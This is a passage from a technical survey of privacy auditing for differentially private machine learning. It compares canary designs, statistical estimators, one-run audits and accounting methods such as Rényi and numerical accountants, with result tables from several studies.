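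Nasr and colleagues give two accounts of how much the artificial dataset contributed. In discussing their results, they write that removing interference from other records tightened the lower bound significantly, but in their conclusion they call the artificial dataset only marginally more effective than a real one such as CIFAR-10. The difference matters because, if the artificial dataset was essential, the accounting bound might be tight only for datasets that nobody would ever use.

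The near-match between 3.6 and 4 is also not very surprising, and the paper gives a short theoretical argument for it. An attacker who controls the gradient can put all of it into one coordinate, where the noise is a single Gaussian draw. The accountant analyses the same one-dimensional problem, and its calculations for sampling and for combining steps are close to exact. The audit therefore tests nearly the same case that the accountant analyses, which makes it a good check on the mathematics and the code.

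### 2023: planting a gradient in ordinary training

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether the accounting is tight only for worst-case datasets. They kept the powerful attacker, who sees every update and can insert any gradient, but trained on ordinary data.

The main canary is a gradient that equals C in one coordinate and zero in all others. At each step the auditor draws two batches, adds the canary to one, and clips and noises both as usual. The auditor then scores each noisy sum by its dot product with the canary, which depends only on the chosen coordinate. A neural network has so many parameters that the canary is nearly at right angles to the gradients of ordinary records, so those gradients barely affect the score.

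After rescaling, the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and their mean is 0 without the canary and 1 with it. Telling these two distributions apart is the problem that defines μ-GDP, with μ = 1/σ for one step. The other records barely affect the result, whether they are real or artificial images, so the auditor does not need a special dataset.

Every training step supplies new scores, so the auditor needs only two training runs, where earlier audits needed thousands. The auditor estimates μ for a single step and multiplies it by √T to get the total for T equally leaky steps. With a μ of 0.1 per step, for example, 400 steps give a total μ of 2, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 10 at δ = 0.00001.

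Nasr, Hayes and colleagues report that their estimates match the accounting bound closely on a range of natural datasets. This largely resolves the ambiguity in the 2021 paper, since an attacker who can write gradients does not need an artificial dataset. Lu and colleagues had suggested that measured leakage depends on the dataset, but Nasr, Hayes and colleagues attribute that dependence mostly to weaker attacks. They have a good case for gradient-space canaries. The argument is weaker for real inputs, because the data determine both the canary's gradient and the gradients that hide it.

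This audit's result is tight, but it confirms only part of the accounting by experiment and relies on theory for the rest. The auditor usually puts the canary in every batch, so the result tests clipping and noise but not the protection from random sampling. The value for the whole run comes from a composition theorem, so the audit does not test composition independently. Neither limit is a flaw when the goal is to find bugs, and the method exposed errors in DP-SGD code that earlier audits had missed.

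The same paper also covers an attacker who sees every step but can plant only real inputs, not gradients. For this attacker, the researchers tried ordinary images with a wrong label, blank images, adversarial examples and a new type of canary. To make the new canary, the auditor tries to change an image so that its gradient is nearly at right angles to the average gradient of the data, a property the planted gradient has by construction.

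A third attacker plants one input before training and sees only the finished model. According to the next paper's summary of earlier work, the 2023 audits using this attacker on CIFAR-10 measured a privacy loss of only about 1.6 when the accounting bound was 8.

### 2024: real inputs, the final model and a chosen start

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, returned to that third attacker, who plants one real input and sees only the final model. They also let this attacker choose the model's starting weights. The accounting bound still applies, because it holds for any starting weights.

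The attacker benefits from a starting model that already fits the ordinary records, because those records then have small gradients and change the model little, while the canary's gradient stays large. To get such a model, the researchers trained without privacy on data similar to the private data. For MNIST, they used half of the dataset and kept the other half for DP-SGD. For CIFAR-10, they trained first on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, and then on half of CIFAR-10.

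The canary was a blank image, which had given the tightest results in earlier audits. The researchers trained 100 models with it and 100 without it, all from the same starting weights. They repeated the audit five times, and the table gives the averages. "Ordinary start" means one fixed set of random weights.

| Accounting bound | MNIST, ordinary start | MNIST, chosen start | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, chosen start |
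|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

At a privacy bound of 10, starting training from chosen initial parameters raised the estimated privacy loss on CIFAR-10 sevenfold. The estimates at a bound of 1 are not very informative, because 200 models are too few to detect a loss that small.

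A further experiment on MNIST supports the explanation that the other records' gradients hide the canary. As preliminary training increased from none to five passes over the data, the average length of the clipped gradients at the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and the estimated privacy loss rose from 3.41 to 6.48. Reducing the number of other records also raised the estimate. With only 100 training images and a bound of 10, the estimates were 7.41 on MNIST and 7.01 on CIFAR-10.

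A large clipping length C had the opposite effect. DP-SGD scales its noise to C regardless of gradient length, so the noise hides a canary whose gradient is much shorter than C. A planted gradient can always have length C, but an attacker with real inputs is limited to the gradients those inputs produce. The audits were looser at C = 10 than at C = 1, and the models were also less accurate. Annamalai and De Cristofaro suggest that a better proof might lower the accounting bound for that setting.

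The highest estimates came from training only the last layer of a large image model pretrained on public data. The auditors used a ClipBKD canary and 1,000 models. At a bound of 10, they report estimates of 9.33 with a chosen start and 9.19 with an ordinary one in their results, but 8.30 and 7.69 in their introduction. Either way, one real input and access to the final model were enough to get close to the accounting bound, even without a chosen start. Training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, the case for which Jagielski and colleagues had designed ClipBKD. It is also a popular way to use DP-SGD, because it takes little compute and gives high accuracy.

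These results undermine the common argument that the accounting is conservative because real attackers cannot plant gradients or see intermediate models. An attacker with neither ability reached a measured privacy loss of 6.48, against a bound of 10, when the whole network was trained. So no valid proof can give a bound much below 6.5 that holds for every starting point and dataset, even if it assumes a hidden-state, input-space attacker.

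The results are less informative about a model trained from random weights on CIFAR-10. The auditors got from 0.69 to 4.96 by changing the model's starting point, which altered how visible the canary was, rather than by using a better attack on the same model. For someone who begins from random weights, the 0.69 result applies, and the true epsilon could be anywhere between 0.69 and 10. Someone who fine-tunes a public model may be closer to the auditors' chosen starting point, especially if an attacker published the model.

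The experiments also used the whole dataset at every step, which removes the privacy protection that random sampling provides. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether audits of this kind can be tight when DP-SGD samples its batches, as it usually does.

### 2026: one model, several canaries

In a more recent comparison, Modi and colleagues varied only the canary. They audited small convolutional networks trained by DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches and an accounting bound of 10. The attacker plants one image and sees only the final model. For each canary, they trained 200 models with it and 200 without it, all from the same starting weights. They also tested their own defence, but the figures here are for plain DP-SGD.

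| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Adversarial image | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 3.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated privacy loss is six times as high with ClipBKD as with a mislabelled image. The training settings, threat model and number of models are the same, and the models classify about 71% of test images correctly in every case. An auditor who had tried only mislabelled images would have reported a loss of 0.47 and might have concluded that the accounting overstated the loss twentyfold. The sixfold difference is due to the weaker attack, not conservative accounting.

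The exact figures are uncertain. A mislabelled image on CIFAR-10 gave 0.73 in another of the researchers' audits instead of 0.47, so audits can differ by a few tenths. The researchers also followed two lenient conventions by choosing the best threshold on the same models they used for the estimate and by assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve. When they set aside half of the models to choose the threshold, the CIFAR-10 estimates fell to 1.52 for ClipBKD, 0.27 for the adversarial image and zero for the mislabelled one. When they also dropped the Gaussian assumption, only ClipBKD stayed above zero, at 0.25. ClipBKD gave the highest estimate on CIFAR-10 under each method. On MNIST, the estimates for the three canaries were between 1.45 and 1.73 with models set aside, which is too close to rank them.

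No type of canary is best everywhere. In tests by Modi and colleagues, a blank image gave a measured privacy loss of only 0.46 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a blank image gave 3.71 in one audit, higher than ClipBKD, and 2.45 in another. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also used a blank image, which may partly explain why they measured only 0.69 on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary initialization. The two CIFAR-10 experiments are not directly comparable, though, because Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained on half as many images and reached only about 54% accuracy.

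Making a weak canary gradually stronger did not steadily raise the estimated privacy loss either. Modi and colleagues blended a blank image with a mislabelled one in five steps. On CIFAR-10 the estimates were 0.46, 0.42, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.73, and on MNIST they stayed between 2.45 and 2.50.

An auditor could also search for the best canary by optimisation, adjusting an image until the final models trained with and without it differ as much as possible. This takes a lot of computation, because each adjustment requires working out how a small change in the image would affect the whole of training. Modi and colleagues instead optimised the canary's loss under the initial weights, with a penalty for gradients large enough to trigger their defence. On MNIST without the defence, the optimised canary gave a measured privacy loss of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the image they started from. The penalty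 probably accounts for some of the drop, since it favours canaries with shorter gradients.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni et al., 2025) optimizes canaries with a compute-intensive method. A metagradient describes how the result of training changes with something the trainer fixes beforehand, in this case the canaries. Since canaries can be optimized this way, hand-made ones such as ClipBKD are unlikely to be the best possible, and estimates that rely on them may still rise.

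### From planted gradients to real records

The tight audits of 2021 and 2023 are often the main evidence for the weak-attack explanation. They show that the accounting bound is close to the true epsilon for an attacker who plants gradients and sees every step, but they give no lower bound on the privacy loss for an attacker limited to real inputs. To extend the result to that attacker, an auditor would need to show that some real record behaves like the planted gradient.

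A short calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose the canary is in every batch and the attacker sees every step. Let r₁ be the length of the canary's gradient at step 1 as a fraction of C, r₂ the same at step 2, and so on up to r_T. Gaussian guarantees add up in squares, so the whole run has

μ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_T²) / σ

A planted gradient has full length at every step, so each fraction is 1 and μ = √T/σ. If the noise is set so that this μ is 2, epsilon is 10 at δ = 0.00001. If a real record's gradient has full length for the first tenth of training and then vanishes because the model has learned the record, its μ is 2 × √0.1, or 0.63, and its epsilon is about 2.6. If the gradient instead stayed at a tenth of the clipping length throughout, μ would be 0.2 and epsilon about 0.7.

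Even a perfect attacker who saw every step could not extract more than that from these records. The 0.69 that Annamalai and De Cristofaro measured on CIFAR-10 could come from a weak attack on a highly exposed canary or from a strong attack on a canary with a small gradient. A tight gradient-space audit of the same code would give the same result in both cases.

Planted gradients can be hard to imitate with real inputs. Modi and colleagues found an attack on their own defence, which drops records with unusually large gradients. The attack plants two groups of gradients that cancel each other until the defence removes one group and exposes the other. The researchers then tried to achieve the same effect with real inputs to a single-layer network, where a record's gradient is easy to aim because it points along the record itself. Inputs with a single large entry, long random vectors and adversarial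 inputs all failed, because the researchers could choose the direction of the gradients but could not control their lengths throughout training.

This failure concerns one complicated attack, so it does not prove that real inputs are harmless. The audits of last-layer training show that a single well-chosen input can bring the measured privacy loss close to the accounting bound. Whether real inputs can match planted gradients seems to depend on the model. In last-layer training, the auditor can calculate in advance which input will stand out, but in a deep network trained from random weights, the link between an input and its gradient changes at every step.

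The stronger attacker is realistic in federated learning, because a malicious participant can insert gradients directly. The participant doesn't need to know everyone else's gradients, since the score in the 2023 audit uses only the noisy update and the canary. The accounting bound is therefore a realistic estimate of the risk from such a participant, and a low result from a loss-based attack is not a reason to relax it.

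For a company that trains in-house and publishes only the final model, the evidence is mixed on whether weak attacks or conservative accounting explains the gap between measured privacy loss and the bound. Low estimates from ordinary attacks are unreliable, since changing only the canary raised one of them sixfold. High estimates have come from conditions that favour the attacker, such as a chosen starting point, a dataset of a few hundred images or a model with one trainable layer. Cebere and colleagues found that with sampled batches a gap can remain when the attacker sees only the final model, even if the attacker can plant gradients.

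## What a limited number of training runs does to the estimate

Auditors estimate error rates from a limited number of trained models, and this alone can keep the measured epsilon far below the accounting bound. With 200 models trained with the canary and 200 without it, the direct formula gives a certified epsilon of only about 4.0, even if the attacker never makes a mistake. If the accounting bound is 8, the measured epsilon is only half the bound, although the attack is perfect and the accounting may be exact.

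### From error counts to a certified bound

Auditors count an attack's false alarms and misses but don't know its true error rates. Most put an upper limit on each rate with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly.

Suppose the attack makes x errors in n runs. The upper limit is the highest error rate at which a count of x or lower would still have some small probability γ. If the attack makes no errors at all, the limit p solves (1 − p)^n = γ, so

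p = 1 − γ^(1/n).

Both upper limits must hold at once, so for 95% confidence overall the auditor gives each one a failure probability of 2.5%. The auditor then uses these limits in place of the observed rates in the ratio formula.

If an attack makes no errors on 200 models per side, the upper confidence limit on both its false positive rate and its false negative rate is p = 1 − 0.025^(1/200), or 1.83%. If either rate were really that high, 200 runs would still show no errors of that kind about once in 40 audits. The certified lower bound on ε is therefore ln((1 − 0.0183 − 0.00001) / 0.0183), which is 4.0.

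If an attack makes no errors in n runs, the upper limit on each error rate is about 3.7/n, so the highest epsilon an audit can certify is about ln(n/3.7). Doubling the number of runs raises that maximum by only 0.7.

| Models on each side | Highest epsilon that a perfect attack can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

To certify an epsilon of 8 this way, an auditor needs a flawless attack and about 11,000 models on each side. For 2,000 trials without an error, *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) gives a consistent result, an epsilon between 5.6 and 6.25 at 90% confidence, depending on the type of interval.

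Small counts lower the certified bound further. Suppose an attack on 10,000 models per side raises one false alarm and detects the canary 11 times. The raw estimate is ln(11), or 2.4. But these counts are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 5.6 in 10,000 and a detection rate as low as 5.5 in 10,000, so the certified bound is zero. Modi and colleagues checked every possible pair of counts for up to 10,000 models per side and found that raw estimates of up to about 2.4 can have a certified bound of zero, and that adding models does not lower the 2.4 figure.

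Some of this caution is unnecessary because Clopper-Pearson limits treat the two error rates separately, and the pair of limits covers more cases than the stated confidence requires. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues instead compute a joint probability distribution for both rates and derive epsilon from it. In their example, an attacker misses 35 of 100 members and raises 25 false alarms on 100 non-members. Separate intervals for the two rates place epsilon between 0.30 and 1.49 at 90% confidence, and the joint calculation places it between 0.52 and 1.27. For an attack with 60% accuracy, the joint method needed just over 500 samples to estimate epsilon to within 0.15, while Clopper-Pearson needed about 1,500. The joint method requires a Bayesian assumption about which error rates were plausible before the audit.

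### A true epsilon of 8 and the best possible attacker

Even without sampling error, an auditor would usually underestimate epsilon, because the direct formula gives the true value at only one threshold, where the events being measured almost never occur.

A mechanism with a Gaussian trade-off curve and an epsilon of exactly 8 at δ = 0.00001 has a μ of about 1.67. For this mechanism, the table lists the highest TPR any attacker can reach at several false positive rates, and the epsilon the ratio formula gives for those exact rates.

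| FPR | Best possible TPR | Epsilon by direct conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 25% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 7.7% | 4.3 |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 5.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.47% | 6.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.10% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.004% | 8.0 |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the best possible attack gives a measured epsilon of 4.3, little more than half the true value of 8. No smaller epsilon than 8 can be proved for the mechanism. To measure 8, an auditor needs a threshold so strict that a model trained without the canary crosses it about once in 100 million runs, and a model trained with the canary about once in 27,000.

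Sampling error lowers the measured privacy loss further. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models on each side, sets the FPR at 0.1% and sees exactly the expected counts, one false alarm and 77 detections. The certified lower bound is then about 2.4. The choice of threshold accounts for 3.7 of the drop from the original 8, and the limited number of runs accounts for another 1.9. A looser threshold with an FPR of 1% gives about the same bound, 2.5, because the counts are more reliable but the highest bound the threshold allows is lower.

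### What a Gaussian fit recovers and what it assumes

Fitting μ-GDP avoids most of this loss. For a Gaussian trade-off curve, the quantity

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

is the same at every threshold. The auditor can therefore measure the error rates where errors are common and easy to count, and calculate what the rare outputs must look like. In the example, a threshold halfway between the two score distributions makes both error rates about 20%. With 1,000 models on each side, both upper limits are about 23%, which gives a μ of at least 1.49 and an epsilon of about 7.0. The direct formula gives 1.2 for the same counts.

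The perfect attack on 400 models has error limits of 1.83%, which convert to a μ of at least 4.2 and so to an epsilon of about 26. An epsilon that large describes events far too rare to appear in 400 runs. The runs show that the two kinds of model are easy to tell apart, but the epsilon of 26 also depends on the assumption that the curve is Gaussian.

Modi and colleagues give two cases where the assumption fails. The first is random sampling. Consider a single step that includes the record with probability one half and adds noise with standard deviation 1. Without the record, the output comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. With the record, it comes from that distribution half the time and from one with mean 1 the other half. However low the output is, it is never more than twice as likely without the record as with it, because the step might have skipped the record. A Gaussian curve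 has no such limit, so no value of μ fits.

The Gaussian conversion can underestimate or overestimate epsilon, depending on the threshold. At δ = 0.00001, the true epsilon of this step is about 3.5. An auditor who sets the threshold at 0.5 finds μ = 0.5 and an epsilon of 2.0. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives μ = 0.75 and an epsilon of about 3.1. At extremely strict thresholds, μ approaches 1 and the converted epsilon rises above the true one.

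The second case is a hidden-state attacker, who sees only the final output. Modi and colleagues describe a two-stage algorithm that draws a random number in the first stage, hides it, and uses the record in the second stage only if the number is positive. The attacker faces the same mixture of distributions as in the sampling example.

The usual justification for the Gaussian fit in long DP-SGD runs is the central limit theorem for privacy, which applies well to an attacker who sees every step. *Let's Ask Gauss* calculates an approximation error of around 0.00000002, hundreds of times smaller than δ, for a run of 2,500 steps with a sampling rate of about 8%. Modi and colleagues point out that the theorem's proof relies on the attacker seeing the intermediate outputs, so it does not cover audits of the final model alone. Those audits also use the Gaussian conversion, so their results are estimates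 that assume a Gaussian shape that has not been proven.

### Auditing with a single training run

Training thousands of copies of a large network for an audit is impractical. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested a shortcut: planting many canaries in each model and treating each canary as a separate trial. This reduced the number of models by up to a factor of 100 without changing the estimates much. But canaries in the same model share noise and batches, so the trials are not independent, and the shortcut had not been proven valid.

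Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a proof that works for one model. Their audit has four steps:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one.
2. Train once, on the ordinary records plus the canaries whose coins came up heads.
3. Score every canary. Guess "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
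4. Count the correct guesses and find the largest epsilon that this count rules out.

The proof is simplest when δ is zero. Before training, the odds that a canary is a member are even. Under differential privacy, the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, even for an attacker who knows which other canaries were included. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 98.2% at an epsilon of 4. The chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses is no higher than it would be with independent trials at that success rate. In an ideal case with 10,000 guesses of which 98.2% are right, the method certifies an epsilon of at least 3.87, when the true value is 4.

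The method gives much weaker results when δ is above zero. Steinke and colleagues show this with an idealised Gaussian mechanism whose exact epsilon is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. With 100,000 canaries, the best result certified an epsilon of only 2.675, using 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 were right. That accuracy of 95.3% corresponds to an epsilon of about 3.0, because even the 1,510 most extreme scores are not extreme enough to show 4.38. Sampling error and δ reduce the certified value further, to 2.675.

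δ matters so much because the theorem has to hold for every algorithm, including one that protects the canaries in most runs but reveals some of them outright in one run out of 20. At 95% confidence, an auditor cannot rule out having observed such a run. In the example, allowing for this possibility multiplies δ by about 1,300, from 0.00001 to 0.013, or 1.3% of the guesses. Steinke and colleagues call such an algorithm pathological and do not expect DP-SGD to resemble it, but they see no obvious general way to exclude it.

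The experiment used a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 planted gradients (canaries) and an attacker who sees every step. At accounting bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered test accuracy from 78% to 76% at the accounting bound of 8. In separate tests with the accounting bound held fixed, the estimate was the same whether training had one step or 1,000. This suggests that the gap does not come from how the accountant adds up the steps.

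Audits limited to real images and the final model gave much looser results. Sampling error was large when there were too few canaries, and the network probably could not memorise them all when there were too many. Adding ordinary training data weakened the audit further. Steinke and colleagues mention two possible explanations, that the theory is loose for this attacker and that the attacks are weak, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

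Later one-run audits recover more of the bound by assuming or using more about the algorithm. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri tested a whole trade-off curve instead of the original method's single pair of epsilon and delta. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, also accounted for abstaining. If an attacker releases only the most confident guess out of an astronomical number, that guess should be almost certainly right, but the older analysis treated it like a randomly chosen guess. Xiang and colleagues model the released guesses as the top-ranked part of a larger sample. They also prove that, for a given trade-off curve, no algorithm lets an attacker make fewer errors than independent trials would, which removes the penalty that grows with the number of canaries.

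With enough canaries, their lower bound matches the known epsilon of a Gaussian mechanism, with and without random sampling. In an extreme test with δ = 0.01, the original method gave no meaningful result with more than 100 canaries, while theirs stayed tight. Xiang and colleagues report higher estimates on DP-SGD than both earlier methods at every setting they tried. These audits must assume that the algorithm's trade-off curve belongs to the family they test, because rejecting one Gaussian curve does not by itself reject the epsilon that the curve implies at a particular δ.

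*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) replaces yes-or-no guesses with a numerical score for each canary. The auditor projects every noisy update onto the canary's gradient and adds up the results over the run. These sums approximately follow one normal distribution for canaries left out of training and another for those included. The auditor estimates both means and both standard deviations, builds a 95% confidence region for these four values, and reports the smallest epsilon consistent with that region. The scores keep information that yes-or-no guesses discard, so 100 canaries gave a tighter bound than nearly 2,500 did with the earlier methods.

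The same work compares three methods on DP-SGD code with a claimed epsilon of 8, first without errors and then with three deliberate ones.

| Code | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | *Let's Ask Gauss* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice the accounted number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
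| Twice the accounted sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error only if its lower bound exceeds 8. The original one-run method detects none of the three errors, the trade-off-curve method detects two, and the Gaussian method detects all three. The attack is essentially the same in every column, so the differences along a row come from the statistical methods.

The Gaussian method gets this power from the strong assumptions that every canary has a gradient of full clipping length at every step and that the ordinary records contribute nothing in the canary's direction. Planted gradients meet the first assumption by construction, and a comparison with 500 simulated runs supported the second. A real image would generally satisfy neither, and nobody has shown a tight one-run audit that uses only the final model.

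An audit of a single training run provides little evidence about failures that affect a whole run at once, and better statistics cannot remove this limit. Suppose a faulty program publishes its whole training set in one run out of 100. No finite epsilon holds for it at δ = 0.00001, yet an audit of one run would miss the fault 99 times in 100. One-run audits can still detect leakage that is spread over many canaries.

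### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

The errors described so far make the measured epsilon too low, but a common shortcut makes it too high. Many auditors try every threshold on the attack's scores, calculate a 95% lower bound for each, and report the largest. Each threshold has its own sampling noise, and the largest bound tends to belong to a threshold where the noise made the attack look stronger. The 95% guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed without looking at those scores.

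Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated Gaussian mechanism, where the true μ is known and the attack is the best possible. They ran 10,000 audits for each combination of μ and sample size. A valid 95% lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. With μ = 2, bounds from the best threshold exceeded the true value in 1.8% of audits with 100 samples per side, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. The rate probably rose because larger samples offer more thresholds to choose from.

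Dorseuil and colleagues reject one defence of the shortcut, that the choice of threshold should not matter because every threshold on a Gaussian curve gives the same μ. They argue that this holds only for the exact curve. An estimated curve is uneven, so an auditor who takes the best point on it picks out the noise.

There are four valid alternatives. The auditor can choose the threshold on one half of the models and calculate the bound on the other half. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure probability among all the thresholds on a fixed list. The DKW inequality adds the same margin to the error rate at every threshold. With 1,000 models per side, that margin is 4.3 percentage points, so this method is useless at very low false positive rates but good in the middle of the curve. K-fold selection splits the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn,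 calculates a stricter bound on the other four, and keeps the largest of the five bounds.

Dorseuil and colleagues reran the main experiments of several published audits 16 times each and recalculated the bounds. Each cell below gives the average for the original method, then the average for the best valid method.

| Audit | Accounting bound 1 | Accounting bound 4 | Accounting bound 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
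| Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (planted gradients, every step visible) | 0.54 → 0.04 | 3.11 → 1.84 | 6.83 → 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro (last layer, final model) | 0.63 → 0.16 | 3.47 → 2.74 | 9.14 → 8.06 (bound of 10) |
| Cebere and colleagues (planted gradients, final model) | 0.72 → 0.49 | 3.31 → 3.01 | 7.11 → 6.60 |
| Steinke and colleagues (one run) | 0.55 → 0.36 | 2.04 → 1.67 | 3.57 → 3.09 |
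| Mahloujifar and colleagues (one run) | 0.70 → 0.47 | 2.69 → 2.13 | 5.18 → 4.39 |

The correction matters most at small bounds, where leakage is small relative to the noise. At a bound of 1, it reduces the estimate from the best-known tight audit to almost zero. At a bound of 24, it lowers the estimate of Cebere and colleagues only from 20.02 to 18.94. One-run audits have the same bias because the auditor chooses the number of guesses after seeing the scores, as Steinke and colleagues acknowledge.

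Jagielski and colleagues chose their threshold on separate models, so their results were already valid. K-fold selection even raised them from 0.15 to 0.20 at a bound of 1 and from 0.94 to 1.10 at a bound of 8.

These corrections weaken one piece of evidence for the weak-attack explanation. With planted gradients and bounds of 4 or more, the uncorrected estimates of Nasr, Hayes and colleagues reach 78% to 88% of the accounting bound, while the corrected ones reach only 46% to 75%. An auditor cannot certify from these numbers alone that the accounting is nearly exact. The theoretical argument that the accounting is tight does not depend on these estimates.

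The result for last-layer training holds up better. If the Gaussian conversion is sound, a corrected value of 8.06 at a bound of 10 still rules out a much smaller epsilon for an attacker who sees only the final model. Dorseuil and colleagues did not rerun the audit of the whole network, for which Annamalai and De Cristofaro reported 6.48. That audit used the same selection method and only 200 models, so correcting its estimate would probably lower it by a larger proportion.

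The corrected figures are not the true values either. In the simulations, the valid methods gave values above the true μ in at most 0.42% of audits, though the 95% level allows 5%. The methods are therefore more cautious than necessary, and Dorseuil and colleagues attribute part of the drop in the table to this caution. On real models the true epsilon is unknown, so nobody can say how much of a given drop comes from removing bias and how much from discarding real evidence. The uncorrected numbers remain useful as estimates of leakage, but they do not have the 95% confidence claimed for them.

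The choice of correction also changes the estimate. For the planted gradients at a bound of 8, the same scores give 5.38 with the DKW inequality, 4.89 with K-fold selection and 3.62 with the Bonferroni correction. The table shows the highest of the valid results, but Dorseuil and colleagues warn that reporting the best of several valid bounds is itself another selection. They recommend choosing a method before seeing any scores, with K-fold selection as a reasonable default.

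## Where the accounting can overstate the loss, and where it understates it

A better proof can lower the accounting bound for a finished training run, and a proof for an attacker who sees only the final model might lower it further. In some published code, the bound is too low because the program does not satisfy the accounting assumptions.

### One training run at 8,421 and at 10

Erlingsson and colleagues used three methods to compute epsilon for the same Purchase-100 training runs, all at δ = 0.00001. The last column shows the true positive rate of their loss-based attack at a 5% false positive rate.

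| Noise multiplier | Naive composition | Advanced composition | Rényi accounting | Attack TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.76 | 51.2 | 4.23 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 6.99 | 125 | 12.3 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 1.06 | 8,421 | 37,722 | 10 | 7.8% |
| 0.44 | 44,770 | 350 million | 100 | 8.9% |

Naive composition adds up the epsilons of the individual steps. Advanced composition allows for cancellation between steps, but one of its terms rises steeply when the per-step epsilon is large. At a noise multiplier of 1.06, it gives a looser bound than naive composition.

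Rényi accounting is a tidier form of the moments accountant that came with DP-SGD in 2016. It measures the distance between the two output distributions P (with the record) and Q (without it) by the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is any number above 1:

D_α = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1)

E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. These divergences add up over the steps of a run, and the accountant converts the total to an epsilon only once, at the end, with

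ε = D_α + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1).

The formula is valid for every α, so the accountant tries many and keeps the smallest result.

Converting the Rényi bound to epsilon still overstates the loss. For a single Gaussian release with μ = 1, D_α is α/2. At δ = 0.00001, the best order is about 5.8, which gives an epsilon of 2.9 + 2.4 = 5.3. The exact epsilon is 4.4, so Rényi accounting overstates it by about a fifth.

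Numerical accountants remove most of that error. They track the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For one step of DP-SGD, the worst-case distribution of this loss is known exactly, and the loss over a run of T steps is the sum of T independent draws from it. The accountant computes the distribution of the sum on a fine grid and then computes epsilon from it. Pradhan and colleagues note that industry and academia have both adopted these tools because their bounds are tighter.

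The accounting is now nearly tight for an attacker who sees every step, because a planted gradient produces the same worst-case distribution that the accountant assumes. For an epsilon in an older paper, it helps to check which accountant produced it, since recalculating may lower it without any new training.

Leakage depends on the noise added in training, so a tighter accountant lowers the epsilon reported for a given model without making the model more private. In practice it can lead to a leakier model, because it allows less noise for the same target epsilon. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) trained models to the same target epsilon under several accounting methods and found that attacks succeeded more often against the models with the more refined accounting. Erlingsson and colleagues regrouped those results by training loss, which reflects how much noise the trainer added. At a loss of about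 0.5, epsilon was 100 under naive and advanced composition, 10 under an intermediate method and 1 under Rényi accounting, but the attack identified a similar number of members each time, between 122 and 157.

### From epsilon to an attacker's advantage

Some of the apparent gap comes from converting epsilon into a prediction of attack success. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the attacker's advantage, TPR minus FPR, by analyzing DP-SGD directly. For a run with an epsilon of 4, the earlier conversion formula allows an advantage of up to about 0.97, while the direct analysis allows at most about 0.36. If half the candidate records are members, an attacker with an advantage of 0.97 guesses right almost always, and one with an advantage of 0.36 guesses right 68% of the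 time.

The earlier formula uses only the pair (ε, δ), so it must also cover an algorithm whose every output changes the odds by a factor of e^4, about 55. DP-SGD changes the odds that much only on very rare outputs. The largest possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which for a Gaussian curve is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. An epsilon of 4 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 0.92, which gives a largest possible advantage of 0.35, close to the published figure.

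For runs with random sampling, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that the worst case is a sequence of one-dimensional steps, each a mixture of a shifted and an unshifted normal distribution. Their proof replaces the last step of DP-SGD with such a step, moves it to the front, where it doesn't depend on the others, and repeats this until every original step has been replaced. The resulting bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and a real adversary can reach it. The bound applies to the add/remove convention and doubles if neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement.

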